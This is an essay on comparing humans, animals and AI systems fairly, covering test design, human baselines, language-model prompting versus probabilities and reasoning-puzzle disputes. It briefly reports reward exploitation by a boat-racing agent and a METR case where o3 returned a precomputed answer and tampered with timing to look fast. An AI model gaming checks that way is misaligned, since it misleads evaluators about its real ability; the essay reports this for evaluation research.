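In *Challenges and Promises of Big Team Comparative Cognition* (2025), Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues recommend testing each species on two versions of a task. Each species first takes a version kept as similar as possible across species, which provides a baseline, and then one adapted to its senses, body and motivation. Alessandroni and colleagues belong to ManyManys, a collaboration that tests many species in many laboratories.

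Some adjustments are unavoidable when the species are very different. A wait of 15 minutes between trials may be reasonable for a fish in its aquarium but not for a monkey in a testing box. A memory test may need smells for one species and pictures for another. Infants may work for an attractive picture, whereas most animals need food or company.

Research on cleaner fish shows why it is useful to test species on both identical and adapted versions of a task. Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012) offered animals two plates with equal amounts of food. The experimenter removed one of the plates if the animal ate from the other first, so the animal could have both only by starting with the removable plate. Cleaner fish face a similar choice in the wild, where visiting fish leave if they have to wait but resident fish stay. Adult cleaner fish outperformed capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans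 on this task. Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan (2016) then gave monkeys computerised versions without a human experimenter, including one closer to the way primates find food. The monkeys did as well on the adapted versions as the fish had done on the original.

The identical version therefore revealed a real difference in how easily the animals handled that set-up, and the adapted version showed that the monkeys could learn the underlying rule. A researcher might have concluded that monkeys couldn't learn the rule after running only the identical version, and would have missed the difference after running only the adapted one.

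Adaptation also lets researchers keep changing a task until a favourite species passes. Alessandroni and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes loosen definitions in a similar way, until a "clever" animal qualifies. Specialists in many species can help design the adapted versions, and agreeing on the criteria before the results come in would leave researchers less room to make such changes.

Large collaborations also have difficulties, because laboratories differ in how their animals grew up, how much testing the animals have done and whether experimenters can separate them from their group. In ManyBabies, a similar collaboration on human infants, each laboratory submitted a video of its procedure so that others could check for differences. If two laboratories get different results, one may have made a mistake, or the two populations may really differ. Boesch's argument about upbringing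 makes the second explanation worth testing.

### Fairer tests for image classifiers

Firestone applied the same reasoning to machines, mainly to the image classifiers of the 2010s. Most of these were convolutional neural networks, which learn to label pictures from large sets of examples. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) reproduces an example in which a network correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence, but labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images, and many took them as proof that networks process images very differently from people. These networks are now far behind the best AI systems, but the experiments still show well how to make a comparison fairer.

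One approach is to limit the machine as people are limited. The human eye loses detail that a network receives, and some adversarial changes are so small that an ordinary display doesn't reproduce them. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for changes that could fool several networks even after each picture had passed through a model of the human retina. These changes had to be much more visible. An altered picture of a cat that the networks labelled a dog also looked more like a dog to people, and people who saw it only briefly tended to call it a dog. Firestone concludes that part of the apparent difference between minds and machines came from the limits of the human eye.

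The retina may not fully explain the result, because the altered pictures also had to fool several networks at once. Firestone notes that people seem more sensitive to changes that fool many networks. Buckner describes this way of fooling people as still controversial. The experiment also leaves open whether people would make the panda mistake if they could perceive the original tiny changes.

A tester can put people under the machine's constraints. Some adversarial images look like meaningless patterns to people, but a network may confidently label one a crossword puzzle. The network has to pick from a fixed list, so Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to do the same. They showed each pattern with the network's label and one or more random labels from its list, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People chose the network's label more often than chance. The network's answer, like theirs, may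 mean only that the label fits better than the others.

But random alternatives are often easy to reject, so agreement in this test may require only a slight resemblance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran five further experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of images and the experiment's design, and none for some kinds of image. The fixed list explains some of the strange labels, but probably not most.

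Sometimes equal constraints make little sense. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because each group values different things. Firestone's remaining principle is to align the task with each subject in this way. His example begins with an experiment by Ullman and colleagues (2016), who cropped photographs into smaller and smaller patches. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch was slightly smaller. The accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people, unlike the networks, recognise objects from indivisible features.

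Ullman and colleagues (2016) found small image patches that people could recognize but often failed to recognize after a slight crop or loss of resolution. Networks' accuracy fell much less on the same patches, but the patches had been selected by testing people. When Funke and colleagues (2020) selected patches by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy fell as sharply as people's had, though people and networks still relied on different parts of a picture. The method may also produce part of the drop, because it selects patches just before the point where recognition fails. If so, the original result was weak evidence of a special human process.

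Firestone's other example of alignment is less convincing. Many networks labeled a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin "elephant", while people called it a cat. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pictures whose texture did not predict the right label, and these networks then used shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along but had no need to. However, the training changed the networks, so the result shows what such a network can learn. The original networks may still have been unable to use shape in this way.

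Language models have similar constraints on their input. They receive text in chunks, and a common number such as 100 may be a single chunk, which makes it harder to add long numbers digit by digit. Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem. People's advantages may also come from preparation. Andrew Lampinen showed this by giving language models practice examples like those given to human participants.

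### Telling same from different

Firestone also describes a difference that seemed to survive a fair comparison. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings of abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or one was inside the other, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one of these same-or-different problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

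None of the three adjustments readily explains the networks' failure. Giving the networks human limitations would hardly have helped, since people did better despite having them. People and networks chose between the same two labels. The drawings were not obviously designed for human eyes, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can learn similar distinctions. Firestone compares the networks to the chimpanzee Nim and concludes with some confidence that these particular networks lacked the ability.

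Later work overturned any broader claim about artificial networks. Funke and colleagues had already trained a larger network to solve the problems, which Firestone describes in a footnote as an inefficient, brute-force solution. Puebla and Bowers (2022) found that networks of this kind did poorly when new shapes looked different from those in training, for example because the lines were drawn differently. The networks had apparently learned features of the training pictures rather than a general idea of sameness. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) tested transformers, a newer type of network, that had already been trained on large collections of other images. After further training on abstract shapes, some of them could tell same from different almost perfectly, even for kinds of picture absent from that further training.

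Kim and colleagues may still have tested their nine networks fairly. Those networks failed, and even the other networks that succeeded needed far more experience with images than a duckling gets. But a fair test of one system supports conclusions only about systems like it. People can build a network with a different design within months, whereas a chimpanzee's brain changes little from one generation to the next. A negative result about "machines" therefore goes out of date much faster than one about apes.

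### Children and AI agents in the same arena

Animal-AI is a virtual arena with tasks based on animal experiments. The subject collects coloured balls that serve as food and avoids hazards such as red "lava". *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) describes a test of 52 children aged six to ten and 30 AI agents on 40 of these tasks. The agents came from a 2019 competition, and most had learned by trial and error from rewards. Their developers knew which objects might appear but had not seen the tasks.

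The children earned about 61% of the available points and the agents about 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on basic navigation and simple food choices, but the children did significantly better on the other eight levels, which included going around barriers and remembering hidden food. Both groups did badly at using tools.

The conditions favoured each side in different ways. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions and the limits of their screens, and they could learn from one task to the next. The agents received their own speed directly as numbers, while the children had to read it from a display. This may be why the two best agents beat the average child on some tasks where the picture went dark at intervals. Among the children, scores seemed to depend more on experience with video games than on age.

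The choice of subjects probably favoured the agents. The researchers excluded any subject that failed too many of the four easiest tasks, which removed 24 of 54 agents but only 7 of 59 children. The agents still did much worse than the children, so selection can't explain the gap. The extra time can't explain it on its own either if the agents reacted faster.

Comparing the same agents' scores under different conditions avoids many of these problems. They did far worse on an easy navigation task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours, although the time limit and controls were the same. Unlike a child, these agents had not seen rooms of many colours, so the result may reflect their narrow training more than any permanent limit on such systems. It does show that in 2019 they had not learned to find food in a general way. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the scores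 do not indicate what current ones can do.

### An inflated picture of human ability

The designers of Animal-AI had assumed that people would find its tasks easy. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, but the average child's score was below the average pass mark. Researchers have made this mistake before. When a crow bent a piece of wire into a hook, the task looked simple by human standards, but children don't reliably think of doing this until they are eight to ten. In another experiment, adults avoided a trap on top of a tube, where it was harmless, even though they knew that things don't fall upwards.

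Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation". It combines a human standard for intelligence with an exaggerated idea of how well people meet it. It can lead to the double standard that Millière warns about, where testers excuse people's mistakes but not a machine's. Buckner connects this with Boesch's complaint. Someone who thinks human intelligence owes little to its surroundings may not notice that the child, but not the chimpanzee, had a parent nearby.

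Buckner uses the idea to answer several criticisms of neural networks, including the complaint that they need too much data. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes seems to learn from a single example, but he suggests counting those ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve distinct images a second, or about 6,000 to 7,000 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay the experience many times during sleep.

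By this method, a baby who looks around for twelve hours a day would see as many images in about a month as there are in ImageNet, a training set of 14 million labelled pictures. This makes the comparison with networks look much less one-sided. However, successive views of one toy are very similar and probably teach a learner less than the same number of pictures of different objects.

Recounting the training examples also does less to narrow the gap between people and machines in board games. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, while Buckner estimates that Lee played at most 50,000 in his life. Counting positions instead of games would raise both numbers but leave the ratio at about 2,000 to one. To catch up, Lee would have had to replay each of his games in his mind about 2,000 times. So AlphaGo probably learned less efficiently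 than Lee, even if critics exaggerate the difference in other cases.

Another criticism is that machines exploit their rewards without solving the intended problem. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner replies that people do this too. Players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a little experience, yet nobody concludes that they misunderstand the game.

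People also exploit rewards in games, so doing so does not prove a lack of intelligence. But observers trust that human players understand the game because the players can explain its story and complete it when they want to. There was no such evidence for the boat agent. An unbiased observer can therefore draw different conclusions from the same odd behaviour in a person and a machine.

A reviewer of Buckner's article also worried that networks may overlook relations between the parts of a picture that seem obvious to people. If so, their mistakes could differ in kind from human ones, even where networks and people make mistakes equally often. Buckner also concedes that researchers can define a competence in different ways, which can make a dispute about what matters look like a dispute about facts. He is most persuasive about critics who demand "real" learning. One definition of it requires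 learners to be able to justify what they have learned with something like a mathematical proof, which would mean that children don't learn to walk or talk.

### Collecting human baselines

The most direct way to correct an inflated view of human ability is to test people on the same tasks. Researchers call the result a human baseline, but published baselines have often been poor. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) criticise well-known comparisons that do not report how many people took part, how researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. One claim that a classifier had beaten humans at labelling images was based on one person's performance.

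Recommendations for comparing people with machines include giving both matching trials, running a small pilot to check that people understand the task, and recording participants' expertise and equipment. Another suggestion is to drop trials that people may find too difficult or frustrating. That may keep participants from giving up, but it will inflate the human score unless researchers also drop those trials from the machine's score.

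Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and found that many were neither rigorous nor well documented. Calling a model "superhuman" can mean that it beat a few tired crowd workers or a group of leading specialists. The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Ordinary adults are a sensible baseline for everyday reasoning, while a company that wants to automate programming needs to know how its own programmers would do.

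Human baselines for AI agents now involve long tasks and skilled people. For *HCAST*, a set of 189 tasks mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, the evaluation organisation METR (2025) collected 563 attempts by people with relevant skills, who spent over 1,500 hours in total and worked under the same conditions as the AI agents. Identical conditions can still put people at a disadvantage, because professionals usually already know the project they are working on. In a small comparison from the same year, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as its maintainers did.

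Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, have automated much of the work of matching test conditions for people and models in psychology experiments. They collected 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 papers. An AI agent converts each experiment into a standard file, and a researcher compares the result with the original and asks for corrections. The same file produces a web page for human participants and a prompt for a model, so people and models get closely matching instructions, materials and possible answers. For 15 of the experiments, Wu and colleagues tested new participants to check that the converted version reproduced the original human results.

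Researchers ran 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, and calculated how much of the variation in average human answers each model's answers could account for. In experiments with text, the best model accounted for 59%. Answers from one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's answers, so random differences between people explain only a small part of the model's shortfall.

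Giving people and models the same instructions doesn't remove every performance factor, since the same words may be clear to a person and misleading to a model, or the reverse. Many of the questions, such as how much each person is to blame for an accident, have no correct answer. The scores measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's, so a model that reasoned better than most people could score low.

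## How the test format changes what a language model shows

A language model can pass and fail a grammar test on the same sentences, depending on the format of the test. These models read text in small pieces called tokens, often whole words, and calculate a probability for every token that could come next. If we treat each word as one token, the probability of a string of $n$ words is the product of these steps:

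$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

A tester who can read these probabilities can compare two sentences without asking the model anything.

### A grammar test in two formats

The strings "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" begin with the same two words, so which is more probable depends on how probable "has" and "have" are after "every child", and on how probable "studied" is after each. If a model gives "has" a probability of 2% and "have" 0.1%, and "studied" is equally likely after either, the correct string is 20 times as probable as the wrong one and the model passes.

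Now the tester numbers the two sentences, asks which is the better English sentence, and compares the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. To answer correctly, the model has to interpret the question, compare two quoted sentences and link the better one to its number. A small model may give "1" the higher probability whatever the sentences are. If the tester presents every pair in both orders, that model will be right half the time, the score expected from guessing, even though it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence itself.

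In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two formats on 735 pairs of sentences like these. They also had models predict the last word of a sentence and choose between a plausible and an implausible ending, such as an archer releasing an arrow versus an archer releasing an interview. They used six models, from Google's Flan-T5 family and OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking the models, and the answers agreed less with the probabilities as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to an explicit question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule of grammar.

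Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether weaker models suffer more from such demands, as younger children do. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For grammar and word prediction they compared explicit questions with probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning they compared free answers with a choice from a list. Where the score was a percentage, they measured the gap between an easier format with accuracy $p_e$ and a harder one with accuracy $p_h$ in log odds:

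$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_e}{1-p_e} - \ln\frac{p_h}{1-p_h}$$

A small model that scores 80% in the easier format and 55% in the harder one has a gap of about 1.2. For a large model that scores 95% and 90%, the gap is about 0.75. Hu and Frank found that the gap usually shrank as models grew, and the trend was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. In one family of models, Pythia, the gap stayed roughly flat. They also followed a single model through its training, and its abilities showed up earlier in the easier formats. A tester who only asks questions could therefore conclude that an ability appears suddenly in large models, even though smaller ones already had some of it.

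The easier format can also overstate a model's ability. In one of the reasoning problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Between those two options, the smaller models slightly favoured the right one, but they favoured various odd answers far more strongly than either. The two-option format counted them as correct even though they would rarely have produced the right answer themselves.

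### Whether string probabilities are the competence

Hu and Levy suggest that if language models have grammatical competence, the natural place to look for it is in the probabilities they assign to strings, and that the models' answers to questions are performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. A person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but a model's probabilities are fixed by its design, its training and the text before it, so he considers its errors to be errors of competence. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes a similar argument about nested sentences, claiming that more time and memory would not change a model's results. A model doesn't improve by waiting, as Katzir says, but it often does better after a few examples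 or when it can write out its reasoning first. Hu and Levy count both as changes in performance.

A more serious problem is that probability and grammaticality are different things. People recognise a doubly nested sentence as correct but unlikely, and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" as wrong but quite likely to occur. The probability of a string also depends on how long it is and how common its words are. Comparing two sentences that differ in one word removes most of this. When sentences differ more, researchers can correct for it with a score that Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes:

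$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $P_m(S)$ is the probability the model gives sentence $S$, $P_u(S)$ is the probability $S$ would have if each word occurred independently at its usual frequency, and $|S|$ is the sentence's length. The score measures how much more probable the words are in this arrangement than their frequencies alone would make them. Even with such corrections, scores from an older type of network correlated only moderately with people's ratings of sentences (0.53).

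Outside grammar, measuring a model's probabilities can make it look less capable than asking it directly. Someone who says "the movie is good" often implies that it isn't excellent. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of inference with 6,000 sets of sentences and six small models. In most cases, the probabilities favoured the implied meaning less often than the models' answers to direct questions did. This may be partly because few people would write "The movie is good. The movie is not excellent." The second sentence is also a word longer than "The movie is excellent", and extra words usually lower a string's probability. Cho's scoring always counts the implied meaning as correct, although people draw some of these inferences only weakly, such as from "warm" to "not hot".

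The probability a model assigns to a string is better understood as one more kind of behaviour. It imposes few extra demands when used to test which of two nearly identical sentences the model treats as grammatical, but it does not measure whether the model understands what a speaker meant.

### Two verbs in a false-belief test

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models on stories like the one in which Sally's marble is moved while she is away. Their 192 versions varied whether the character sees the move, which of the two places the story mentions first, and whether the last line ends "thinks the book is in the" or "goes to get the book from the". A model passed if it gave the right place a higher probability than the other place as the next word. The table gives results for two OLMo 2 models at the end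 of their main training. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the character believes | Last line | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "thinks" | 94% | 98% |
| False | "goes to get" | 54% | 83% |
| True | "thinks" | 19% | 35% |
| True | "goes to get" | 90% | 75% |

The third row suggests that a simpler process than understanding false beliefs produces both models' near-perfect scores in the first row, which a test using only the first row would miss. People tend to write "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong and "Alex knows" otherwise, so a model trained on their text may learn to follow "thinks" with whatever contradicts the facts. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation by extracting the difference in a model's internal activity between the two wordings and adding it when the model processed stories with "goes to get". This raised scores on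 false beliefs and lowered them on true ones, as the explanation predicts.

Van Duijn and colleagues credit one model in these experiments with competence despite its trouble with the answer format. But changing the verb reversed the probabilities themselves, so removing the answer format eliminated one performance factor and left another, the choice of verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack all understanding of belief, because the word "thinks" may be interfering with real social reasoning. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, though the difference is much smaller than for the models.

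### Instructions and examples

What the subject learns about the task beforehand also affects the result. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) gave four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red" and checked whether "holds" was more probable than "hold". Without "near the cabinets", the models were usually right, and the largest was almost perfect. With those three words, all four did worse than chance when a singular noun such as "man" stood between two plural ones, so the plurals were misleading them. People in an earlier Italian experiment also found the inner verb hard, but stayed above chance.

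The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen each sentence with no introduction. Andrew Lampinen (2024) therefore gave two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model a few example sentences before each test sentence. According to Lappin, with just two examples the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost every structure. Both improved further with eight examples, so the gain didn't come only from using better models than GPT-2. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and, Millière reports, found that even trained participants were close to chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, which suggests that they were still learning during the test.

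Examples may reveal an ability or teach one, and this difference matters here as much as it did for the crows that learned to track a moving hand. Two sentences can hardly teach a model which English nouns are plural or how relative clauses work, but the model can infer from them that the text is a series of carefully written sentences where the verbs matter. It could also copy a pattern from the examples, for instance if the right verb were plural in every one. A tester can rule out copying by balancing the examples or by choosing ones that don't contain the structure under test.

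Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave models examples that didn't contain the structure being tested, so the examples can't have taught it to them. After reading a doubly nested sentence such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", the model had to say whom the student liked. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were right 98% of the time. People were right 32% of the time, but the comparison is unfair to them because they saw one word every half second, couldn't look back, and had five seconds to answer, while a model has the whole sentence available throughout.

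On two levels of nesting, then, the best models no longer have the weakness that Lakretz and colleagues found in GPT-2. But *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on up to six levels, and they did worse with each added level. As the nesting deepened, they also relied increasingly on plausibility, so their scores fell most on sentences that described unlikely events.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters with further training, makes it harder to tell whether a model already had an ability or was taught it, because thousands of examples can create a new skill. If a few dozen examples produce a large improvement that extends to unfamiliar types of problem, the model probably had most of the ability already. If it needs thousands and improves only on problems like those it practised, the training probably taught it the skill. Giving the same examples to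 a weaker model is a useful control, because if that model improves just as much, the examples may have taught the skill. These checks don't give a sharp boundary, since a model can have part of an ability and learn the rest.

### Side tasks in letter puzzles

A test may also require a second skill that comes more easily to one subject than to another. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy. One kind used strings of letters. For example, if "a b c" becomes "a b e", what does "m n o" become? The answer is "m n q", because the last letter moves forward two places.

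Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and models the same puzzles in shuffled alphabets. If the alphabet begins k, d, x, r, m, b and "k d x" becomes "k d m", then "d x r" should become "d x b". People still did well, but the models' scores dropped. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy and had relied on familiarity with the normal alphabet.

Webb and his colleagues (2024) replied that the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did poorly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

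The result with code is good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, because even with a program to do the counting, GPT-4 still had to work out from the example what to count and which letter to replace. But it doesn't establish a fully general ability. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so the models could work with it to some extent. They later found that GPT models also did worse on digit puzzles when the blank was somewhere other than the usual last position, a change that requires no extra counting. The models in this dispute are now several generations old. AI agents now routinely run code, so counting along a list is no longer much of an obstacle for them, but these older results don't settle how current models would handle the moved blank.

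### Room to compute

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to solve a problem that needs many steps if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation before it answers. Reasoning models are language models with extra training to write out these steps at length.

Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can go over a problem repeatedly without writing anything. In one problem, someone putting glow sticks in jars to make small lamps needed larger jars because something was too big. The model had to choose whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. After a few rounds, it favoured "jars". With more rounds, the same model given the same question switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

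Amouyal and colleagues found a similar effect with sentences that are easy to misread, such as "The chef hired last month worked overtime", where somebody else hired the chef. GPT-5 averaged 47% on these sentences with little reasoning and about 89% with much more. But when the smallest model they tested reasoned first, its score across all the sentence types fell by about 26 percentage points.

The best-known dispute about how much room models have to compute began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but beyond some point both kinds failed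 completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, though they were still well within their length limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that models could solve a large Tower of Hanoi when asked for a short program instead of a list of moves.

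The complaint about impossible puzzles was correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so the models received zero for not solving it. This doesn't explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with only solvable puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reasoning models solved versions with more than 100 pairs.

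The argument about output limits was only partly right. A tower of $n$ discs needs at least $2^n - 1$ moves. At about ten tokens per move, ten discs need 1,023 moves and about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, which would exceed that limit, but the models' accuracy had already fallen to about zero by ten discs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also let models solve the tower a few moves at a time, which removes the limit, and the models still had difficulty at around eight discs.

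Part of the apparent collapse may come from the scoring, because a single wrong move ruins the whole answer. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right in the Tower of Hanoi, its chance of solving the puzzle is 97% with five discs, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. A very small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, although a model may give up on a long list of moves that it could have finished.

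Writing the program is weaker evidence than the reply suggested, because many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi and a model could reproduce one from memory. Still, the models' ability to write the program makes it unlikely that they failed because they didn't know the method.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) later solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave a small OpenAI model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The result reflects the whole system, including the people who divided up the task, but it shows that a system built from language models can solve such puzzles. An agent that can run code can now produce the full list of moves with a short program. Apple's finding now supports only the narrower claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying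 out a long procedure without help, even when they had the steps.

### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf sort the mistakes that lead people to underrate language models into two biases. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the competence, without considering what else might have caused the failure. The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to assume that a model that succeeds by a different process from the human one can't really have the competence.

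Performance factors can even come from inside the model. Researchers trained small networks to do addition in which the totals wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At one stage of training, a network had developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with it. Its scores on new sums improved only after further training removed the memorised answers. The researchers found the general method by examining the network's internal workings. No change to the wording of the test would have revealed it at that stage.

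Millière and Rathkopf argue against mechanistic chauvinism by applying their standard of generality. By that standard, a model with its own reliable method of addition can add, even if no person would do it that way. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) presents a harder case. It studies mainly one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and identifies components that detect when a representation no longer matches the world. The same components respond to a character's outdated belief and to an outdated photograph. A mechanism that covers more cases is hardly less general, though a critic could say that the model therefore isn't thinking about minds. The paper leaves open whether the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs.

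The standard of generality can also count against a model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe evidence that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each of which works for a narrow range of numbers. Together the rules handle more than memorised sums, but they are not a method that works for any numbers. Whether they count as competence depends on how many sums they cover, which a tester can find out only by trying unusual ones.

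### Success without the competence

Overrating a model is as easy as underrating it. In one false-belief story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who reads the label expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman (2023) changed the story so that the bag was transparent. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often failed to recognise that a person who can see the popcorn will not be fooled. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the third row of the OLMo 2 table shows a similar failure in newer models.

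A model can also answer from memory without having seen the exact question, because it may have seen enough similar ones to learn what usually comes next. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and didn't find their test stories, but they still suspect that the largest model had learned the general plot of such tests. Familiarity also affects skills that seem mechanical. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. Reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them.

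Models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, which suggested that they had learned the layout of the streets. When researchers forced them to take unusual but valid detours, their performance collapsed. A map reconstructed from the models' predictions contained many streets that couldn't exist. Sensible journeys use only a small part of the street network, so a model could do well on them without an accurate map.

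AI agents can also cheat. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, the model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared very fast. This took considerable skill, but the test was meant to measure a different skill, so the attempt doesn't show whether o3 could have sped up the program honestly.

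Even when an instruction improves a model's performance, the obvious explanation may be wrong. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses between working and shirking while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices, so a good player had to anticipate it. Every model that was told to predict the employer's move before choosing earned more. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, predicted the employer's moves worse than chance, so better predictions can't explain its gain. Players who changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped simply by making Gemini less repetitive.

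GPT-5 needed no such instruction. It earned about as much as people in this game and beat them in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. The people had only three or four seconds for each choice, so these results don't establish that GPT-5 is better at understanding opponents. The results do count against the view that the strongest models succeed only on familiar stories, because a player can't win over many rounds by recalling how a story ends.

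Rane and colleagues (2025) discuss what evaluators of language models can learn from research on animals. To control for this kind of success, they advise researchers to design controls as if they were trying to refute their own hypothesis, to vary the materials, and to study the types of mistake as well as the score. Their example is transitive inference, the ability to conclude that B beats D because B beats C and C beats D. Researchers commonly teach animals a series in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, rewarding them for choosing the winner of each pair. Choosing A over E is weak evidence of inference, since A has always brought a reward and E never has. A preference for B over D is better evidence, because each has won one pairing and lost one, so a simple record of rewards doesn't favour either.

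With a language model, a tester also has to rule out answers that come from general knowledge. A model that ranks an elephant as heavier than a mouse may have remembered the answer instead of inferring it, so made-up names are safer. But unfamiliar materials can add new task demands. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet to prevent models from succeeding by memory, but this also made the counting harder. A tester can check for this with a control task that has the same extra demand but doesn't need the competence being tested, such as asking for the letter two places after "r" in the shuffled alphabet. If a model can do that and still fails the analogy, trouble with counting is a much less convincing explanation for the failure.

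## Failures of motivation rather than ability

A subject can have the skills a test requires and not use them. An animal may know where the food is but not be hungry, and a language model that can measure something accurately may give a rough guess instead. Researchers use a model's "motivation" to mean whatever determines whether it uses an ability, which needn't involve any feeling. To tell a lack of motivation from a lack of ability, a tester can give the subject a better reason to succeed at the same task, or measure the ability separately in a task that takes little effort.

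### Rats in a maze without food

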